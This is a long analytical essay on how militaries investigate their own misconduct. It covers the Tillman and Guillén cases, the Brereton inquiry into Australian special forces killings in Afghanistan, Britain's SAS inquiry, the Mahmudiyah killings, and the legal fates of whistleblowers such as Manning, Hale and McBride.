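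On 21 April 2005 Tillman's father wrote a letter setting out his objections to Jones's report. The Army's inspector general concluded that they should be reviewed independently, and in June referred them to the Defense Department's inspector general. McCain and six other members of Congress also sent questions. The Defense Department's inspector general then asked the CID to investigate the shooting. Two years before the CID re-enacted it, the Rangers' lawyer had kept detectives from learning that there was anything to investigate. They went to Afghanistan in April 2006 and carried out the re-enactment on the ridge where the shooting took place.

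Acting Army secretary Pete Geren received both reports in March 2007. WVTF's *Mother Questions Tillman's Death in Fog of War* (2008) quotes his admission that "We as an Army failed in our duty to the Tillman family". The House committee held its first hearing four weeks later. Kevin credited his mother with getting the investigations opened, and the dates support his account. The Army had established the cause of death without outside pressure, but did not seriously examine its own conduct until the family demanded it. There was a similar division between the killings and the cover-up at My Lai.

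### Lies, mistakes and missing memories

The strongest finding of dishonesty was against Kensinger. He had testified that he first heard of possible friendly fire from a colonel the night before the memorial service. The Department of Defense Inspector General found that Yellen had told him about a week earlier and that another officer had handed him McChrystal's message on 30 April. The colonel said he had learned of it from Kensinger, after the service. Kensinger conceded his memory might be wrong, but the IG concluded that he had given misleading testimony.

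The IG also held Bailey, Nixon and McChrystal accountable for the inaccurate medal recommendation. Wallace disciplined seven officers, including Kensinger. But the Army overruled the recommendation to hold McChrystal accountable, the Associated Press (2010) reported.

The inspector general found too little evidence that Nixon had delayed telling the family for an improper reason. Nixon had reported his suspicion to his superiors within two days and had sent Kauzlarich's findings up for approval, which suggests he did not plan to hide the cause of death permanently.

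The medal papers look worse. The major who drafted the account of Tillman's heroism remembered deleting the phrase "by enemy fire" because he had since learned that this was untrue. The finished account did not say who had killed Tillman, but it contained several inaccurate statements and would have misled almost any reader. The IG accepted that the commanders honestly thought Tillman deserved the medal. They pointed out that he had run towards an ambush to protect other Rangers, and the man beside him believed that Tillman had saved his life. The commanders could have made that case without the false witness statements in the medal papers, and nobody has established who wrote those statements.

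Pat Tillman's brother Kevin believed that officials had invented a heroic death to distract the public from Abu Ghraib and the fighting in Fallujah. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform sought evidence from senior officials, but mostly found what it called "a near universal lack of recall". White House staff had sent or received nearly 200 emails about Tillman on the day after his death, but the White House gave the committee none that discussed friendly fire. Seven former White House officials and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld could not remember when they had learned of the friendly fire.

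Tom Davis, the committee's senior Republican, agreed that officials had been careless and incompetent but objected to treating faded memories and missing emails as signs of a conspiracy. He was right that the committee could not prove one. Still, it is odd that a White House so interested in Tillman's death left no written reaction to the news that its first account was wrong.

### Vanessa Guillén's murder, complaints and disappearance

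Specialist Vanessa Guillén, 20, repaired small arms at Fort Hood. On 22 April 2020 she went to an armoury where Specialist Aaron Robinson worked, and disappeared. According to the federal complaint against his girlfriend, Cecily Aguilar, Robinson killed Guillén there with a hammer and removed her body in a large box. He and Aguilar then dismembered the body and buried it beside a river. Witnesses told detectives in May that they had seen Robinson moving a heavy box, but he was still free when workmen found remains on 30 June. He fled the base and shot himself as police approached. Aguilar later pleaded guilty to helping him and received a 30-year sentence.

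Guillén had told relatives and friends that someone at work was sexually harassing her. In July 2020 Army investigators said they had no credible evidence of this. The following April the Army published a command investigation by General John Murray, which found that a supervisor had harassed her in 2019. She had informally reported harassment twice, and her leaders had failed to act. The supervisor was not Robinson, and Murray found no link between the harassment and the murder. Guillén's family was apparently wrong to suspect such a link, but it was right that she had been harassed.

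The Army also mishandled the search for Guillén. She had left her car keys, bank card and identity card at work, so she probably had not gone away by choice. Her unit nevertheless listed her as absent without leave two days later, a status that treats a missing soldier as a possible offender. The Army changed its rules that autumn. Commanders may now list a soldier as "absent-unknown" for up to 48 hours while they search, and they need evidence that the absence is voluntary before they call it desertion or absence without leave.

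### The review of Fort Hood

Guillén's mother, Gloria, and her sisters Mayra and Lupe held protests outside the base and spoke constantly to reporters. They first used a hashtag to ask for help finding her. Under a second one, #IAmVanessaGuillen, thousands of current and former service members described their own experiences of harassment and assault. This made the complaints visible together in public, whereas commanders normally see them one at a time and can treat each as an isolated dispute.

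Representative Sylvia Garcia of Houston, the Guillén family's home city, took up the case, and dozens of other members of Congress called for an investigation. The League of United Latin American Citizens, a civil rights group, urged young Latinas not to enlist, which threatened the Army's recruiting. In July 2020 Army secretary Ryan McCarthy ordered an independent review.

McCarthy appointed five civilians, led by a former FBI official, Chris Swecker. Their Fort Hood Independent Review Committee did not reinvestigate the murder. It asked whether the base's leaders had made it safe to report sexual assault and harassment, and it used several methods because soldiers might not trust any single one:

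- **Survey.** More than 31,000 people answered an anonymous questionnaire.
- **Interviews.** The committee spoke privately to 647 people, 503 of them women soldiers, and met more than 1,800 soldiers in groups.
- **Records.** Its staff examined crime figures, case files and the work of the base's sexual assault programme.

The committee found 93 of the women's accounts of sexual assault credible, but only 59 had been reported, so more than a third were missing from official figures. The women were not a random sample, so this proportion may not hold for the whole base, but service-wide surveys also show that many victims never report. Soldiers told the committee that they feared ostracism, damage to their careers and a lack of confidentiality.

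In December 2020 the committee reported that Fort Hood's leaders had allowed a "permissive environment" for assault and harassment. It also found that the CID's office there had too few experienced agents. The Army used the base as a training ground for new detectives, transferred them often and gave them other duties, so beginners handled complicated cases. The Army fired or suspended 14 leaders the day it released the report. The following year it gave the CID a civilian director, as the Navy had done for its own investigators after Tailhook.

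### Who decides on prosecution now?

Members of Congress introduced the I Am Vanessa Guillén Act in September 2020. It never passed as a separate law, but Congress put much of it into the defense bill that President Biden signed in December 2021. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had been trying since 2013 to take decisions on serious crimes away from commanders, and a Pentagon commission recommended a similar change in 2021. The Guillén family helped Gillibrand win votes she had lacked for years.

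Since 28 December 2023, military lawyers called special trial counsel have decided whether to prosecute murder, rape, sexual assault, domestic violence and certain other offences. Their chiefs report to the civilian secretary of each service, and commanders cannot overrule their decisions to prosecute. Sexual harassment became a specific military crime in 2022. Special trial counsel also decide whether to prosecute it if the offence occurred after 1 January 2025 and a formal complaint has been substantiated. As of 2026, commanders still decide whether to prosecute most other military offences.

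The 2021 law also requires someone outside the immediate chain of command to investigate formal harassment complaints. That addresses Guillén's experience more directly than the change in prosecutors, but only partly, because she complained informally to people in her unit. Neither an outside investigator nor a special trial counsel can act on a complaint that a sergeant doesn't report.

### Whose relatives get an answer?

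Parents and siblings can persist when subordinates usually cannot, because the Army has little power over relatives. Kevin Tillman was still a Ranger during the first inquiries into his brother Pat's death, but their parents were free to accuse generals of lying. Army rules also entitle relatives to a briefing on an investigation into a soldier's death. Members of Congress take a political risk if they ignore a bereaved constituent. The Bend Bulletin's *Pat Tillman’s mother recalls journey for facts* reported that lawmakers let his mother, Mary, read uncensored documents that journalists could not get.

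Most families lack the Tillmans' fame. The Army told the parents of Specialist Jesse Buryj that the enemy had killed him in Iraq in May 2004, and they waited nine months to learn that he had died from friendly fire. At a campaign rally, they asked President Bush for help. A campaign official later called, but only to ask Buryj's mother to appear in an advertisement. Karen Meredith learned after fifteen months that a gun on her son's own vehicle, not a sniper, had killed him.

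Relatives of foreign victims have much less power to force disclosure. When the appeals of Gul Mudin's uncle to the Americans in Maywand failed, he had no representative in Washington to call. The Haditha families needed an American magazine's lawsuit to get even a few photographs released.

An Afghan soldier called Thani died beside Tillman. Rangers had mistaken him for an enemy and shot him. His death raised the same questions as Tillman's, but Nixon's written order for the first investigation named only Tillman. Army detectives did not identify Thani until April 2006, when they went to Afghanistan for an inquiry that Tillman's family had demanded.

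## When have official bodies uncovered misconduct before the press?

The Tillman and Guillén families had to force the Army to examine its own conduct. In Australia, however, the head of the army asked for an inquiry in March 2016 into rumours that special forces had murdered prisoners in Afghanistan. Journalists published their main disclosures more than a year later, which makes this the strongest evidence that institutions can act before they are exposed. American detectives also identified the soldiers who murdered an Iraqi family near Mahmudiyah in 2006 before the public had heard of the crime. In Britain, officers recorded suspicions about their own special forces in 2011, but nobody investigated those suspicions until Afghan families went to court.

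### What soldiers told a sociologist

Most of the Australian special forces in Afghanistan came from the Special Air Service Regiment (SAS) and the 2nd Commando Regiment. In 2015, after the main operation had ended, their commander, Major General Jeffrey Sengelman, hired the sociologist Samantha Crompvoets to study how well his units worked with the rest of the defence force.

Samantha Crompvoets was not studying war crimes, but people kept bringing them up. The *Afghanistan Inquiry Report* (2020), by the Inspector-General of the Australian Defence Force, describes how people told her that soldiers had competed over body counts, shot villagers who ran from helicopters, and killed men they had tied up. Some of her informants would speak only anonymously and by telephone, because they feared for their families' safety or their careers. Only one described seeing such events. The others said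 the stories were common knowledge.

Sengelman also invited everyone in his command to write to him about unacceptable behaviour. He received 209 letters and said that none contained evidence of a crime. This offers limited reassurance, because he had promised confidentiality only if no criminal activity came to light, so a soldier who wrote about a murder would not have been protected.

On 9 March 2016 Sengelman took his concerns to the Chief of Army, Lieutenant General Angus Campbell. Three weeks later Campbell asked the inspector-general to investigate. The inspector-general is outside the chain of command and has powers close to those of a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry. Such inquiries normally stop and call the police when they find evidence of a crime, but Campbell suggested this one might have to carry on because soldiers would otherwise stay silent.

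Crompvoets attached examples of earlier press articles about "death squads" and cover-ups, and remarked that such stories disappeared as soon as they emerged. But the request came from Sengelman's worries and Crompvoets's interviews, and no particular article seems to have prompted it.

### How did Brereton get soldiers to talk?

The inspector-general gave the job to Paul Brereton, a major general in the Army Reserve and a serving judge of the Supreme Court of New South Wales. Brereton began in May 2016 with no deadline and no specific crime to investigate. His team asked a sample of soldiers from each unit whether they had heard stories like those Crompvoets had collected. Most denied having heard even a rumour. When questioned, some witnesses used their training in resisting interrogation.

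Brereton could compel people to answer questions even if the answers incriminated them. In return, the law barred prosecutors from using a witness's answers, or any evidence found directly or indirectly through them, against that witness. Prosecutors could still use both against other people. The IGADF judged that soldiers would probably not have broken their silence without these immunities, but accepted that some of those involved would escape prosecution because of them.

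The inquiry also took a long time. The first important information arrived in about May 2017 and was all hearsay or deduction. Reluctant witnesses began to give direct evidence in June 2018, and most of the evidence about the worst crimes came between September 2019 and March 2020. Some witnesses who at first said they had "heard rumours" admitted in a second, third or fourth interview that they had watched a killing or taken part in one. The team travelled to Kabul in July 2019 to hear Afghan witnesses. In total, it interviewed 423 people and reviewed more than 20,000 documents and 25,000 images.

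In November 2020 the defence force published a redacted version of the report. Brereton had found credible information that Australian soldiers unlawfully killed 39 people in 23 incidents and cruelly treated two others. He implicated 25 current or former personnel. Most of the victims were prisoners, and none of the killings resulted from a doubtful decision in the heat of battle. Some patrol commanders, who were corporals or sergeants, had ordered junior soldiers to shoot a prisoner as their first kill, a practice known as "blooding". Soldiers then put weapons or radios, called "throwdowns", beside the bodies.

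"Credible information" meant roughly that there were reasonable grounds for suspicion. It was not a finding of guilt, even on the balance of probabilities. Brereton recommended that police investigate 19 people. His team examined another 28 incidents in detail but could not substantiate the allegations.

### What had earlier inquiries missed?

The defence force had investigated some deaths at the time. An officer would make a "quick assessment" of a complaint, and sometimes another would conduct a longer inquiry. Neither process uncovered the murders. The IGADF found that the assessing officers generally collected evidence to refute a complaint and took soldiers' accounts on trust. They tended to dismiss Afghan complainants as insurgent propagandists or people who wanted compensation. The officers who ran the longer inquiries lacked some of the skills needed to investigate murder.

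Headquarters staff unknowingly helped to hide murders by embellishing reports with stock phrases, so that every shooting appeared to comply with the rules of engagement and nobody higher up would ask questions. Soldiers learned which phrases kept their superiors from asking.

Brereton found no evidence that any officer above the patrol commanders had known about the murders, and concluded that these officers had not failed to take reasonable steps to detect them. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with his own account of officers who sanitised reports and did not challenge what patrols told them. It also invites suspicion because Campbell had commanded Australia's forces in the Middle East in 2011, and the report largely excused that headquarters. Nothing suggests that Campbell influenced the findings, and the inquiry stated that he had not tried to, but an outside body would not have raised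 this suspicion. In 2024 the government took medals away from some of the officers who had commanded the soldiers involved.

### What did journalists add?

The inquiry had been running for 14 months when the ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, published stories in July 2017 based on documents leaked by David McBride, a military lawyer. The journalist Chris Masters published a book about the special forces that October. In June 2018, Fairfax newspapers began a series of articles about an SAS soldier they later named as Ben Roberts-Smith, a holder of the Victoria Cross, Australia's highest award for bravery.

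Brereton received his first direct evidence in the same month that those articles appeared, so the publicity may have encouraged some witnesses. But it cannot explain most of the evidence, which came more than a year later.

The journalists contributed mainly by telling the public about particular killings and men, since the inquiry worked in private and published no names. In March 2020 the ABC broadcast helmet-camera footage of a soldier shooting an Afghan man lying in a field. In 2023 police charged a former SAS soldier, Oliver Schulz, with murder over the shooting. Roberts-Smith sued the newspapers for defamation and lost the same year. The judge found that the newspapers had proved, to the civil standard, that he was involved in the murder of unarmed Afghans. His appeals failed in 2025.

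Police arrested Roberts-Smith in April 2026, ten years after Campbell asked for the inquiry. According to The New Daily's *'Never committed a war crime'* (2026), they charged him with murdering five unarmed detainees, or ordering their murders, between 2009 and 2012. He denies it and told a radio interviewer, "I didn't bloody murder anyone." Holmes (2026) reported in *The aspect of the Ben Roberts-Smith case Sly finds ‘quite interesting’* that he was on bail in late October.

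### Britain's suspicions of 2011

Early in the inquiry, Brereton's team went to London to learn how the British had investigated similar allegations, though the British example now seems more useful as a warning than as a model.

Prospect's *A failed military police investigation?* (2026) describes internal documents that a public inquiry has since released. In February 2011 a senior officer on the staff of the director of special forces began to question why the people killed in some raids far outnumbered the weapons recovered. A note from March recorded a conversation in which a member of a special forces unit reportedly said it was "standard procedure" to kill all men of fighting age, even after restraining them. Soldiers then photographed the dead with weapons the men had not been using. In April another officer reported this to the director in writing.

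British law required a commanding officer to make sure the service police knew of any allegation or circumstances suggesting a serious offence, whether or not the officer believed the allegation. The director did not refer the matter to the police. He signed a document agreeing with legal advice that the use of force had been lawful, and the notes went into storage.

The military police began to investigate only after lawyers sued the government in 2014 over some of the deaths. The investigators eventually received the 2011 documents, but they did not question every witness or secure all the evidence, and they closed the case in 2019 without charges. Alan Pughsley, a former chief constable who reviewed their work for the public inquiry, blamed weak leadership, poor structure and repeated changes of strategy and staff. His report is preliminary, and Prospect stresses that the documents do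 not prove the killings were unlawful.

Two Afghan families asked the High Court to rule that the government had not investigated the matter properly. One claimant, Saifullah Yar, had lost four relatives in a raid in February 2011. His case forced the Ministry of Defence to disclose emails in which officers had doubted the official accounts of such raids. The BBC and The Sunday Times reported on the failed police investigation in 2019. In July 2022 the BBC's *Panorama* alleged that one squadron of the British SAS had killed 54 people in suspicious circumstances in six months. That December the ministry announced the Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan, led by a senior judge, Charles Haddon-Cave. The courts and the press both helped bring about the inquiry, but much of their best evidence came from officers who had written down their suspicions years before.

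The inquiry is examining the deaths, what commanders did about the concerns and whether the earlier investigations were adequate, according to Forces News' *Alleged SAS executions and claims of a cover-up*. Overton's *£58m and counting* (2026) reports that by September 2026 it had cost £58 million and published no findings. Later that month the ministry admitted a "regrettable failure" after the discovery of 97 million files, according to Overton's *MoD admits ‘regrettable failure’ after 97 million files found* (2026). Canada's Somalia inquiry had a similar but much smaller problem with defence department records.

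Overton's *Military police investigator accuses senior officers of obstructing SAS murder inquiry* (2026) reports that in October a military police investigator alleged that senior officers had obstructed the murder investigation and prevented detectives from examining key evidence. The inquiry's investigators have found 10,000 photographs from the raids, but most of the SAS personnel they approached would not answer questions, according to Overton's *Most SAS soldiers refused to answer questions over alleged unlawful killings* (2026). Haddon-Cave can order witnesses to appear, but British law, unlike the rules for Brereton's inquiry, lets them refuse to incriminate themselves. That difference may explain some of the refusals.

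### Justin Watt's report

The American case moved much faster once a report reached the right people, although the killers first covered up the crime. On 12 March 2006 Sergeant Paul Cortez and other soldiers from a checkpoint near Yusufiyah, south of Baghdad, went to the home of the Janabi family. They raped Abeer al-Janabi, who was 14, and murdered her, her parents and her six-year-old sister. The crime is named after Mahmudiyah, a nearby town.

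Iraqi soldiers told the Americans about the bodies that day. The Army sent a team to investigate, led by Cortez and another sergeant, Anthony Yribe. Cortez and another member of the team had taken part in the crime. According to the Office of the Federal Defender's *Motion to Dismiss* (2008), Yribe found a round of ammunition that could have linked American troops to the killings, and let Cortez get rid of it. The team blamed insurgents for the killings.

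Within hours of the murders, Private Steven Green told his squad leader, Yribe, what he had done. This confession was the first warning, and Yribe had a duty to act on it. Yribe questioned Green again the next day and told him to get out of the Army. In May the Army discharged Green with a diagnosis of personality disorder. This account comes from Green's lawyers, who wanted to show that his superiors had pushed him out to protect themselves, but Yribe had testified that Green confessed to him and that he had not reported the confessions.

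On 16 June insurgents overran a checkpoint that the same unit was guarding, killed one soldier and captured two others, whom they later murdered. When Yribe heard about the attack, he told Private Justin Watt that Green was a murderer, according to Fandom's *Mahmudiyah killings*. Watt had not witnessed the crime. He expected his commanders to doubt him, so on 22 June he asked to see a mental health counsellor, hoping to reach Army investigators that way.

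He was right to worry about his commanders. The battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel Thomas Kunk, questioned Yribe, who lied to him. Recoil reports that Kunk exposed Watt as the source, then drove away with his convoy and left him at the base. "I thought I was a dead man," Watt recalled. Breach Bang Clear's *War Crimes, Hard Choices, and Harder Consequences* points out that even if Kunk was certain the accusation was false, he should have moved Watt to safety.

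Besides Kunk, Sergeant John Diem also knew about the crime, because Watt had told him. Diem decided within seconds to report it and then had hours on guard duty to reconsider, according to Breach Bang Clear's *Sergeant John Diem*. He reported it without knowing that Watt had already come forward, and his platoon's leaders and the company commander passed the information up. Two reports from different soldiers would have been much harder for any one officer to dismiss.

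Major General James Thurman, who commanded American forces in the Baghdad area, ordered a criminal investigation. Prosecutors filed a sealed complaint against Green on 30 June, eight days after Watt came forward, and the military announced the investigation the same day. On 8 July the Army charged Cortez and three others. Courts-martial sentenced three of the men to between 90 and 110 years, with parole possible after ten, and a fourth to five years as an accessory. A civilian court sentenced Green to life in prison, and the Sixth Circuit upheld the sentence in *United States v. Green* (2011).

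The Army later featured Watt in a training video, Mcdonald's *Stand Strong* (2014). It paid less attention to why the crime had stayed hidden for 14 weeks. Cushman's *Chain of Command Performance of Duty* (2011) found that the platoon leader and company commander had moved to other posts in the normal way, and that the Army had promoted Kunk to colonel. Cushman, a retired general who had once commanded the same brigade, thought better supervision would have made the crime unlikely.

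### What did the successful inquiries have in common?

| Case | First warning | Effective inquiry | Public exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Afghan complaints during the war | Brereton, 2016–20 | Press reports from 2017; official report in 2020 |
| Britain | Officers' written concerns, early 2011 | None completed | Press reports and court cases, 2019–22 |
| Mahmudiyah | Green's confession, 12 March 2006 | Army detectives, June 2006 | 30 June 2006 |

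In Australia and Iraq, a general with enough authority backed the investigation, and the investigators came from outside the unit. The same was true of the Army inspector general's inquiry into My Lai in 1969. The team whose investigation led to Leonard Francis's arrest in 2013 also kept its work from the Navy officials he might have bribed. In Britain, the director of special forces received the warning and had to decide whether to call the police, but was also responsible for the units it concerned and so had much to lose.

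Investigators also had to overcome witnesses' fear. Brereton compelled witnesses to testify under immunity. Watt had no effective protection, and the investigation relied heavily on his courage and Diem's. How long an inquiry takes depends largely on the information it starts with. Watt could tell detectives which family had died and name a suspect, so they needed days, whereas Brereton started with anonymous stories and needed four years.

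### Does an inquiry count if it starts years late?

Almost all the killings that Brereton identified took place between 2009 and 2013, so his inquiry came too late to prevent them. The IGADF wrote that the defence force had taken ownership of the problem "as the rumours began to emerge". This is too generous, since Afghans had complained during the war and newspapers had printed similar stories for years. There was also some outside pressure, because Australia is a member of the International Criminal Court, which can step in when a country fails to investigate its own war crimes. The report listed keeping Australians out of foreign courts as one reason for the inquiry.

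Even so, no reporter, court or legislator was about to force Campbell to act in March 2016, and he could have ignored the rumours. Journalists could not have compelled hundreds of soldiers to testify or offered them immunity. The inquiry is therefore a counterexample to the claim that public exposure must always come first.

The Australian case is much weaker evidence that soldiers could safely report a murder when it happened. A junior SAS soldier who wanted to stop a killing in 2012 would have had to accuse his patrol commander, who could end his career and whom the IGADF described as a "demigod" to his subordinates. An Afghan villager who complained would probably have met an officer looking for reasons not to believe him.

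## What happens to military insiders who take evidence outside?

David McBride, the Australian military lawyer whose documents the ABC used in its 2017 stories about special forces in Afghanistan, went to prison in May 2024. By then, police had charged one soldier with a murder there, but no court had convicted anyone. American and Israeli insiders have also faced serious legal trouble after evidence from their work reached the press. American law treats a soldier who goes to Congress very differently from one who goes to a newspaper, even if both have the same evidence.

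### What American law protects

The Military Whistleblower Protection Act of 1988, now section 1034 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, forbids anyone to punish service members for reporting wrongdoing to certain people, including members of Congress, inspectors general, military investigators and auditors, and the chain of command. It also protects testimony at a court-martial. Service members need only reasonably believe that their information is evidence of a crime, gross mismanagement, abuse of authority or a similar wrong. Reprisal can include a bad evaluation, an unwanted transfer or an investigation started out of spite.

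The Military Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover disclosures to the press. If a sergeant tells a reporter about falsified maintenance records and loses a promotion over it, the act offers no remedy. It also doesn't protect unlawful communications, which matters most for classified material. A soldier can take secret evidence of a crime to an inspector general who is cleared to see it, but giving the same document to a journalist can be a crime under the Espionage Act of 1917, which has no public-interest defence.

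Retaliation has also become a separate military offence. *Title 10, §932*, as published by PolicyRisk, allows a court-martial to try anyone subject to military law who punishes or threatens a person for reporting a crime or making a protected communication. In practice, most complainants depend on an inspector general. In December 2025, the Defense Department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) finished investigating a typical allegation. An Army Reserve colonel had lost duties at an Army War College seminar, allegedly for contacting members of Congress.

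The latest official figures give little indication of how often reprisal complaints succeed. According to the DoW OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026), the office concluded 15 administrative investigations between October 2025 and March 2026. That total combines cases of reprisal, misconduct by senior officials, and "restriction" (trying to stop troops from contacting Congress or an inspector general). The published summary does not give the number of reprisal complaints received or upheld. In earlier years, investigators upheld only a small minority of them.

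Officials explain the low share by pointing out that many complaints lack something the law requires. For example, the commander may not have known about the report, or may have had another good reason for the transfer. Advocates reply that almost any commander can find another reason. They also object that federal civilian employees are better protected, because an agency accused of reprisal must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. Military investigators only weigh which account is more likely, and courts have held that service members cannot sue under the act.

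Military reprisal investigations are also slow. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2015 that they had recently taken an average of 526 days, almost three times the Defense Department's limit. A complainant may have left the service by the time the investigation ends.

### Manning's 700,000 files

In early 2010 Chelsea Manning, a 22-year-old Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave more than 700,000 files to WikiLeaks, a website that publishes secret documents. The files included about 250,000 diplomatic cables and hundreds of thousands of battlefield reports from Iraq and Afghanistan. The best-known item was a video of a 2007 helicopter attack in Baghdad that killed about a dozen people, including two Reuters employees.

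Only a small part of this material showed misconduct. The Army had already investigated the helicopter attack and cleared the crew, and Reuters had been asking for the video for more than two years without success. The battlefield reports contained stronger evidence. In them, American soldiers had repeatedly recorded torture by Iraqi forces, which they had orders not to investigate further unless coalition troops were involved. One cable included a letter from a United Nations investigator about allegations that American troops had handcuffed and shot an Iraqi family, including small children, in 2006.

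Manning made little use of internal channels. She told her court-martial that she had raised one matter with a superior, the arrest of Iraqis for printing criticism of their prime minister, and that he had dismissed it. She did not take the matter to an inspector general or to Congress, and it was unrelated to most of what she released.

The Army charged Chelsea Manning with 22 offences, the most serious being aiding the enemy. The judge, Colonel Denise Lind, kept most evidence about Manning's motives out of the trial until sentencing. Lind acquitted her of aiding the enemy but convicted her of most of the other charges, including several under the Espionage Act. In August 2013, Lind sentenced her to 35 years in prison. President Obama commuted the sentence, and Manning left prison in May 2017 after seven years in custody. An Army appeals court upheld her conviction the following year.

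### Hale and the drone strikes

Daniel Hale helped find targets for drone strikes while serving in the Air Force in Afghanistan. In 2014, as a civilian contractor at an intelligence agency, he gave a reporter secret documents about the strikes, and The Intercept published them the next year. One document showed that during five months of a campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan, nearly nine in ten of the people killed by airstrikes were not the intended targets.

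The government regarded these strikes as lawful, so Hale exposed the results of a policy more than a crime. He is not known to have made a formal complaint first. A complaint would probably have achieved little, because an inspector general can investigate whether a strike broke the rules but has no authority to decide that the rules let too many bystanders die.

Prosecutors charged Hale in 2019, mainly under the Espionage Act. He pleaded guilty to one count in 2021 and received 45 months in prison. His lawyers could use his motives only to ask for a lighter sentence. Judge Liam O'Grady told him he could have spoken out about drone killings without taking documents. That is true, but without the documents, officials could simply have disputed his numbers. Hale left prison in 2024.

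### McBride's "totally different story"

McBride tried much harder to use internal channels. He was a legal officer for Australia's special forces in Afghanistan in 2013, and came to believe that military police were treating soldiers as murder suspects without good reason. In May 2014 he complained to the defence force's inspector-general and to the federal police, who told him he had not described a crime. His full submission that August defended soldiers' conduct in five incidents, including the shooting of two detainees.

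The inspector-general took McBride seriously, according to the Supreme Court of the Australian Capital Territory's *R v McBride (No 4)* (2024). An officer identified 65 concerns in his submission, and a former judge and a naval captain investigated. In August 2015 McBride learned that the investigators could not substantiate many of his complaints but had found some of the military police's search warrants invalid. He read their report and raised no objection with the inspector-general's office.

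He had not waited for it before going outside. In late 2014 or early 2015 he gave his submission and its supporting documents, most of them secret, to two journalists, neither of whom published anything. In 2016 he gave these documents and more than a hundred others to Dan Oakes of the ABC.

McBride wanted Oakes to report that the army was hounding good soldiers. Oakes read the documents, found another witness and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. McBride told police that he told Oakes "Never call me again" when Oakes called to warn him that the story would say the SAS killed people unnecessarily.

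The ABC's stories concerned credible allegations of murder, as the Brereton inquiry later found, but that inquiry had begun long before the defence force learned of McBride's leaks. Brereton took some lines of inquiry from McBride's submission and emailed him in August 2016 asking to talk. McBride did not reply and has no memory of the email. His supporters praise him for exposing war crimes, which his documents helped to do, but that was not really his aim.

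Prosecutors charged McBride with theft and with giving military information to journalists. The second offence has no maximum prison term. In 2014, the inspector-general's staff had explained how he could bring his complaint under an Australian law that can give whistleblowers immunity, but he declined. He claimed the immunity after his arrest, then dropped the claim when it came to a hearing in October 2022.

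That left him arguing that his oath of service obliged him to act in the public interest, even against lawful orders. In November 2023 the trial judge, David Mossop, ruled that the jury could not acquit him on that basis. McBride failed to get permission to appeal and pleaded guilty the next day. Michael West Media's *Whistleblower David McBride walks free from prison* (2026) reports that the plea also followed the federal government's successful request to keep sensitive evidence out of the trial.

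Mossop sentenced McBride to five years and eight months. In May 2025 an appeal court unanimously rejected the argument about his oath. The judges said the oath required him to do his duty "according to the law" (Euronews, 2025). The High Court of Australia ended his appeals that October in *McBride v The King* (2025). He left prison on parole on 13 August 2026, after 27 months. Garbutt-Young and Brown report in *'Happy to be out'* that he will serve the rest of his sentence in the community under strict conditions.

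### The Sde Teiman video

As the Israeli army's chief lawyer, Major General Yifat Tomer-Yerushalmi ran an internal channel for handling evidence of misconduct. In July 2024 military police detained reservists from a guard unit called Force 100 on suspicion of severely abusing a Palestinian prisoner at Sde Teiman, a detention camp in southern Israel. Right-wing protesters, including members of parliament, broke into the base in support of the soldiers. In August an Israeli television channel broadcast leaked security-camera footage of guards surrounding a prisoner and hiding him behind riot shields. Military prosecutors charged five reservists the following February and described serious internal injuries.

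Tomer-Yerushalmi resigned in October 2025 and admitted approving the leak. She said she had wanted to counter false propaganda against the army's law enforcement. Police arrested her within days, and she moved from prison to house arrest on 7 November, according to a caption in *Pro-Netanyahu TV network takes down report on former top IDF lawyer* (Jaffa, 2026).

By mid-November 2026, prosecutors had charged all of the four except Tomer-Yerushalmi, so no court has considered whether the public interest could justify her leak. The Jerusalem Post's *High Court freezes legal proceedings of former IDF legal chief Tomer-Yerushalmi* (2026) describes an allegation that she was also involved in giving the court false information. This may be a more serious problem for her than the leak, because a public-interest argument that might excuse showing the video to viewers could hardly excuse misleading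 judges about who had done so.

The case has stalled over who should supervise it. In November 2025 Israel's High Court let the justice minister, Yariv Levin, appoint an outside overseer under certain conditions, but NEWSru.co.il (2026) reports that nobody took up the post. Police said in February that they had finished their work. On 12 August 2026 the court allowed the state attorney to proceed with the case, but about two weeks later a judge froze it after a lawmaker from Levin's party asked for another hearing. An expanded panel met on 15 November. Bandel (2026), reporting for Ynet, quotes the court's president as saying that it would consider only whether a politician may appoint such an overseer, not her conduct.

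Tomer-Yerushalmi's successor dropped the indictment against the soldiers. Yoaz (2026), in a commentary for Zman Yisrael, stresses that this was not an acquittal and did not erase the serious evidence. Yoaz is not neutral, since he represents a group that opposes Levin in court. The soldiers are now suing the army, the police and others for wrongful arrest and defamation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Force 100 soldiers implicated in Sde Teiman Affair sue IDF, police, others* (2026). Israel National News' *‘Blood libel against IDF soldiers’* (2026) reported that Defence Minister Israel Katz called the affair a "blood libel" and ordered the army's chief to revoke Tomer-Yerushalmi's rights. The leak gave the soldiers a grievance that does not depend on what happened to the prisoner.

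### Who can judge the harm?

Governments argue that one person cannot judge what a disclosure will do. The facts that McBride agreed with prosecutors give a good reason for this, which is that an adversary can combine pieces of information that each look harmless. Australia also had to warn its allies that outsiders might have seen their secrets, because McBride had kept the documents in a cupboard at home while prospective buyers walked through the house, though there is no evidence that any of them looked at the documents. Mossop said McBride had become "obsessed with the correctness of his own opinions", Lawyers Weekly reported. McBride also appears to have been wrong about the main issue, since he thought the army was investigating its special forces too much.

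The argument is strongest against bulk leaks. Manning could not have read 700,000 files before handing them over. In 2011 WikiLeaks published the cables unedited, with the names of people who had spoken to American diplomats in confidence, and the State Department helped some of them move. But the harm was much smaller than officials had predicted in 2010. The general who had led the Pentagon's review of the damage testified at Manning's sentencing that he could not name anyone killed because of the leak.

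Defenders of the leakers reply that internal channels were closed to them. This argument is persuasive for Hale, whose complaint was about the policy itself, and partly persuasive for Manning, given how long Reuters had sought the video. It is weak for McBride, who went to journalists before hearing the outcome of a former judge's months-long review of his complaints.

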